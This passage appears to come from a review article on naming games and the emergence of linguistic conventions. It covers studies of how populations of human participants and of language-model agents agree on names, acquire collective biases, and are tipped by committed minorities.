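The players therefore gave similar meanings the same word until doing so caused misunderstandings. When Karjus and colleagues supplied ten words for the ten meanings, the difference disappeared, and people in both conditions tended to give similar meanings different words. The researchers excluded many pairs recruited online who did little better than guessing, so the results apply only to people who built a working code.

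A naming game whose meanings are bare labels cannot reproduce this pattern, since "obj-3" is no more like "obj-4" than like "obj-9". The category game reproduces half of it, because a name there always spreads to neighbouring hues. On the other half, Steels and Belpaeme point out that people who eat mushrooms need finer colour categories if only a slight shade of orange separates edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. In their model, agents should develop more colour words when the colours they have to tell apart are closer together.

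### Change after agreement

Recorded languages keep changing long after their speakers agree on words, and this is the feature that simulations reproduce least well. In the naming game, names stop changing once every agent has the same ones. In the minimal version, names can coexist indefinitely below the critical value of β, but none replaces another the way "will" replaced "shall".

In the category game, the long stable period eventually ends. If an agent has ten conversations about colour a day, agreement takes about three years and the stable period lasts up to 270 years. After that, the boundaries between colours drift until some meet, and the number of names falls. Baronchelli and colleagues call this drop unrealistic and compare only the stable period with real languages. Recorded languages gain colour names one after another, and in his reply to Steels and Belpaeme, David Bimler quotes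 Kay and Luisa Maffi's statement that languages rarely or never lose a basic one. The agents instead reach their final number of names by starting with too many and merging them.

Steels and Kaplan came closer to real language change when they added errors and newcomers to their simulation and saw "bagi" become "kugo" one letter at a time. But they measured time in interactions and chose the error rate themselves. Comparing the pace of this change with the history of a real word would first require measuring how often people mishear each other and how often they talk about the thing the word names.

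## Populations of language models

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large body of human writing to predict text. The neural agents of Toquebiau and colleagues began with random parameters, but a language model can already use many human languages before its first interaction. Researchers can therefore run a naming game without programming any rule for storing, weighting or deleting names. They describe the game in ordinary English, and the name the model writes back is the agent's move.

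### The game as a text

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, built populations of 24 agents this way, with a single model behind each population. In every interaction, the program draws two agents at random and sends the model a separate text for each. This text, the prompt, contains:

- the rules, under which Player 1 and Player 2 each pick one of ten letters at the same moment,
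- the payoffs, which are 100 points each if the letters match and minus 50 each if they don't,
- a record of the agent's last five interactions, with both choices, the payoffs and the running score,
- a request to say which letter Player 1 should pick.

As in the experiment in which people named a face, neither agent is a speaker or a hearer. The program shuffles the ten letters every time so that no letter gains an advantage from its place in the list. The prompt describes a game of 100 rounds with one Player 2 and never mentions a population, although the partner keeps changing.

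The agents have no explicit lexicon or word weights. A record of the last five interactions replaces the stored forms, and habits that the model acquired in training replace the step sizes. The oldest interaction drops out when a sixth comes in, so the agents lose information, as most of the learning rules tested by Spike and colleagues required. The researchers supply the letters, so the agents don't invent anything. There is only one thing to name, so no letter can become ambiguous.

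Populations of all four models tested reached consensus. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached it by population round 15 (population rounds scale the number of interactions to the number of agents). Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. The curves were close to that of the minimal naming game restricted to ten names. Llama 3 populations of 200 agents also reached consensus in about the same number of rounds, and so did agents that could choose from the whole alphabet.

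### A preference that single agents lacked

Some letters won much more often than others, though equally good letters should win about equally often. The letters that won most often differed between models.

Agents' initial preferences explain part of why populations favour some letters over others. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most picked A before they had any record to go on, and their populations settled on A. But Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations still favoured some of the ten letters, even though their agents had no detectable initial preference among them.

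To find the cause, Flint Ashery and colleagues cut the choice to two letters, Q and M. With an empty record, Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. After one interaction, an agent nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and switched to its partner's letter after a mismatch. This amounts to Kaplan's rule of saying whatever one last heard, and it still favoured neither letter. The preference showed up in the third interaction:

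| The agent's first two interactions | Latest partner said M: chance of saying M next | Latest partner said Q: chance of saying Q next |
|---|---|---|
| Two failures | 85% | 45% |
| Success, then failure | 94% | 84% |
| Failure, then success | 100% | 99.6% |
| Two successes | 99.9% | 98.9% |

The two columns would be the same for an agent with no preference, but the agent favors M in every row, by far the most after two failures. Averaged over the eight histories in the table, an agent says M 56% of the time. Its later partners therefore hear M more often, which makes them more likely to say it too.

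All 40 Llama 3.1 populations settled on the letter M, as did all 40 Llama 3 populations and 36 of the 40 Llama 2 populations. Claude populations settled on M in 26 of 40 runs. A fair coin flipped 40 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve, so this is weak evidence that Claude populations favor one of the two letters over the other.

Developers usually train a language model to follow instructions after it has learned to predict text. This later training does not seem to be the source of the preference. A version of Llama 3.1 without it showed a 63% preference for one string as early as the second interaction when choosing between two random strings of characters.

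### Overturning an agreed name

The researchers then started populations in full agreement on Q or M and added agents that always said the other letter. The table shows how many of these committed agents each population needed to switch.

| Model | Agents | To overturn M, the favoured letter | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
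| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents, and 16 agents out of 24 is a majority. Claude's 21% is close to the 25% that Centola and colleagues found with people, but the thresholds vary so much that one of them was likely to be near the human figure. The numbers are also rough, because they come from ten runs each, or three for Llama 3, whose agents remembered only three interactions.

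In populations of language models, the tipping point depends on which name the population has already adopted, whereas in the minimal naming game it is about 10% for every name.

### Replacing the model with a table

A live model has to produce an answer for every agent in every interaction, which makes large populations very expensive. Three of the same researchers and a fourth found a way round this. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, noted that an agent with two words and a memory of five interactions can have only a limited number of records. Each remembered interaction has four possible outcomes, since the agent and its partner each said one of two words. The number of possible records is therefore

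1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

The researchers prompted the model once with each record and listed in a table the probabilities it assigned to the two words. A simulated agent looks up its current record in the table and draws a word with those probabilities. Runs with the tables closely matched runs with live models. The method works because a model's parameters don't change during the game, so the same record always gives the same probabilities.

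The researchers made tables for four models: Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, Qwen's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4. They took eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his", from a collection designed to detect stereotypes. With 24 agents and 1,000 runs per pair, interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in several ways. Llama and GPT agents already leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their populations chose it even more often. Where agents had no preference between "White" and "African", their populations favoured "African". Where agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", their populations usually settled on "gay". Results also differed between models. The models' agents began with nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", but QwQ and Phi populations converged on "her", while Llama and GPT populations converged on "his".

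The preference grew with the size of the population. For GPT agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs ending in "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and finally 100%. Beyond a certain size, every run that reached consensus ended with the same word. Two agents were enough for this with Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", while QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White" needed about 10,000.

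Size matters because chance matters less in a large group. If each agent first picks one of two words by tossing a coin, the share that picks a given word typically differs from one half by about 10 percentage points among 24 agents, but by only half a point among 10,000. A lead of 10 points can outweigh the agents' later preference, and a lead of half a point usually can't. For very large populations, Flint and colleagues leave chance out altogether. If x_k is the share of agents with record k, then

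dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j)

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with record i has record k after meeting an agent with record j. The first term counts agents that leave record k, and the double sum counts those that arrive at it. The same starting point always leads to the same outcome. In most cases, consensus on the favoured word is stable. Consensus on the other word is sometimes unstable and sometimes stable, but even when it is stable, a large population that begins with empty records never reaches it. For two pairs, "old" and "young" and "less" and "more", large Llama populations never agreed and went on using both words.

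In the minimal naming game, by contrast, the winning name stays unpredictable at any population size. Guilbeault and colleagues' larger groups of people also settled on much the same names, but they did so because those names occurred to many of them, while the agents in this study do so because of how they react to what they have heard. A version of this study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026.

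### Who meets whom

In October 2026, Passaro, Flint and colleagues, in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the same tables and placed 1,000 to 100,000 agents on networks. In the sparsest networks, every agent had four neighbours chosen at random. In the most uneven networks, most agents had only a few neighbours, but a few hubs had up to 100.

Four models and eleven word pairs gave 44 combinations. Except for the two Llama pairs that don't settle, every combination reached consensus in every run on every network. In 40 of these 42, the same word won most runs whatever the network. Both exceptions involved GPT. With 100,000 agents mixing freely, "she" beat "he" in every run, but when each agent had four neighbours, "he" won every run. The pair "tall" and "short" reversed in a similar way. So even in a large population, the model and the words do not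 always determine the winner.

Sparse networks slowed agreement, as they do in the minimal naming game. With four neighbours each, QwQ agents took up to 12 times as long as with free mixing, but with 16 neighbours no pair took more than 1.8 times as long. Llama was the only exception, with three of its pairs agreeing faster on sparse networks. One of its two unsettled pairs also reached consensus on a sparse network, but only when agents kept the same neighbours throughout.

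The hubs turned out to be the weak point. On the most uneven network, with 10,000 agents, the typical share of committed agents needed to overturn an agreed word was:

| Where the committed agents sit | Share needed (median) |
|---|---|
| On the hubs | 3% |
| At random | 16% |
| On the agents with fewest neighbours | 35% |

For most models, populations on networks were also easier to tip than populations that mixed freely, so earlier figures may overstate how well networked populations resist tipping. The order in the table held in every condition tested. The percentages are less certain guides to real systems, because an agent that is a table of 1,365 rows can't notice that some of its partners never change their answer or ask another agent about it, while agents that exchange free text could.

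### When the model supplies the form

In the studies described so far, the models only chose among names that researchers gave them. Other studies look at vocabularies that the models shape or invent.

In *Searching for Structure* (2024), by Tom Kouwenhoven, Max Peeperkorn and Tessa Verhoef, two models named objects that differed in properties such as colour, shape and amount. The models started with an arbitrary vocabulary that had a separate, unrelated word for each object. As one generation passed the language to the next, parts of words came to stand for parts of the meaning. A follow-up, *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), by Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, compared pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs, and found that vocabularies emerged that allowed reliable communication.

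In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) asked where a model should store its words. Two agents running on GPT-5.4 mini played Lewis's signalling game for 200 rounds. The eight objects in the game were each red or blue, round or square, and large or small. The sender saw four of them, one marked as the target, and wrote a code of two or three letters. The receiver saw the same four and had to pick the target, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. The researchers supplied the letters, and the sender decided what each combination meant.

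Both agents always saw their last 20 rounds. In four of the five versions they also had something more lasting. The table shows their success in the last 50 rounds, with 27 possible codes.

| What the agents had besides the last 20 rounds | Success |
|---|---|
| A public table of codes that had worked, kept by the program | 83% |
| Nothing | 66% |
| A private notebook of up to 150 words, rewritten every round | 65% |
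| A private list of ten entries, edited one at a time | 53% |
| The same list and a general note | 46% |

The best-performing version is the least interesting for the origin of words, because the program kept the records and showed them to both agents. The private lists did badly because the agents did not prune them, so outdated and conflicting entries piled up, as synonyms did in Loetzsch's lexicons without alignment. The notebook was more useful with other sets of codes. With 25 codes it reached 87%, compared with 75% for recent rounds alone. With 64 codes, the figures were 76% and 58%, and showing agents 40 recent rounds instead of 20 did not help in that case.

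With only eight codes for eight objects, both versions averaged 54%, and runs tended either to go well or to get stuck early. Giving each object its own code then requires all eight codes, so none is left to replace one that two objects share. If a sender assigned codes at random, all eight objects would get different codes 0.24% of the time with eight codes available and 29% of the time with 25.

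With notebooks, senders sometimes gave an established code to a different object, which made the receiver's experience useless. The prompt told senders to reuse their codes and give different objects different ones. This put into writing the bias against ambiguous forms that Spike and colleagues call for. Even so, most senders used six codes or fewer for the eight objects. The study has only two agents with fixed roles, and the researchers ran most settings once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

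The work closest to the weighted lexicon is *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models*, in which the models coin the words. Agents look at computer-generated pictures of creatures, rocks and artefacts that have no name in any language. A separate vision model turns each picture into 512 numbers. The language model, gpt-oss-20b, makes up a word by combining three syllables from a set of 45, which allows 91,125 words, and the program rejects any that are already English.

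Each agent keeps its words in a private database outside the language model. An entry contains the word, the 512 numbers and a confidence score between 0 and 1, which starts at 0. The speaker picks an object and a word for it. The hearer sees the object but not the word, and offers a word of its own. If the words match, both agents' confidence rises by 0.25; otherwise it falls by 0.20. Each then learns what the other said.

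The language model can look up the score before it decides whether to keep its word or adopt its partner's. Unlike Loetzsch's weight, the score does not trigger any rule that makes an agent use or delete a word.

In a run with five agents and five objects, the first success came in round 35 and the last failure in round 165. Two agents agreed on names for three objects in 16 rounds on average. Twenty agents with ten objects needed 4,572 rounds, or about 46 per agent for each object. The number of different words rose and then fell, as it does in the naming game.

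The agents had a good deal of help agreeing on words. The program checks each new word so that an agent doesn't end up with two words for one object or one word for two objects. All agents see through the same vision model, so they never disagree about what an object looks like. *Lexical Consensus* suggests that this matters. Its agents contain no language model, and the simplest of them store a word such as "slithy" as the average of its example pictures. Feedback between these agents improved their agreement, but *Lexical Consensus* attributes most of the agreement to their shared vision model. The agents in the study of unfamiliar objects invent the words themselves, but their prompt tells them that they belong to a large population and must all converge on one lexicon.

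### Emergence or recall?

Language models' training text includes research on conventions. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argued that agents in the experiment with letters might only be reproducing findings from that text. They gave the game's description to 14 models and asked whether it resembled any known theory, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models named a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice. Fewer, but still many, predicted that the game would converge. Barrie and Törnberg add that disguising the names would not help, because models could still recognize the game from its structure. They note a similar problem with people, since economics students reach the textbook outcome in coordination games more often than others do.

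In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked the models whether the prompt described one opponent or a population, and the models always answered one opponent. The two-player advice to stick with the first success would work against consensus in a population, because pairs that followed it would stay divided. The agents did not follow it. In the table of Llama 3.1's choices, an agent that had succeeded with one letter and then met a partner who used the other switched at least 84% of the time. The reply also cites Llama 3.1 populations that abandoned an agreed letter unprompted, which textbooks do not recommend.

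Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the program makes agreement trivial by narrowing an agent's options to the last matching name. The reply defends this as a standard part of the naming game. The later work with tables answers the objection better, because nearly all populations still agreed when the record lost only its oldest entry.

The models' recall of published research doesn't explain the details of what the populations did. But their habit of repeating successes and copying partners after failures clearly came from training, and it accounts for most of what they did. They learned this habit from human writing, whereas Loetzsch's agents follow rules written by a programmer. Simulations and proofs had already shown that such habits lead a population to agree. The models could not have learned from a textbook which name would win, but in large populations this too depends almost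 entirely on the trained model and the network, and very little on the history of the run.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) turns this concern into tests that don't depend on what goes on inside an agent. A group has a norm if its members come to behave alike, if the behaviour depends on how they reward or punish one another, and if repeated runs under similar conditions can end differently. The 24 agents choosing among ten letters meet all three conditions, but the third only weakly, because some letters win so often. The very large populations fail the third because the agents' inherited preferences fix the outcome in advance, so Anagnou and Salge don't count the agreement as a norm. Lewis's definition is more lenient on this point, requiring only that some other regularity would have worked as well.

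Passing the tests does not show what models would pursue without an incentive, because the prompts offered them points. Anagnou and Salge contrast this with an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which models often gave up a correct answer after reading that several other participants had chosen the same wrong one. No points were at stake, and no other agent was present to approve or object. Anagnou and Salge attribute this conformity to the people whose writing the models were trained on. They propose experiments that leave out explicit payoffs, put several agents together and compare each model before and after its developers trained it to follow instructions. A prompt without payoffs would also look less like a textbook coordination game, so recall would be a less likely explanation for any agreement.
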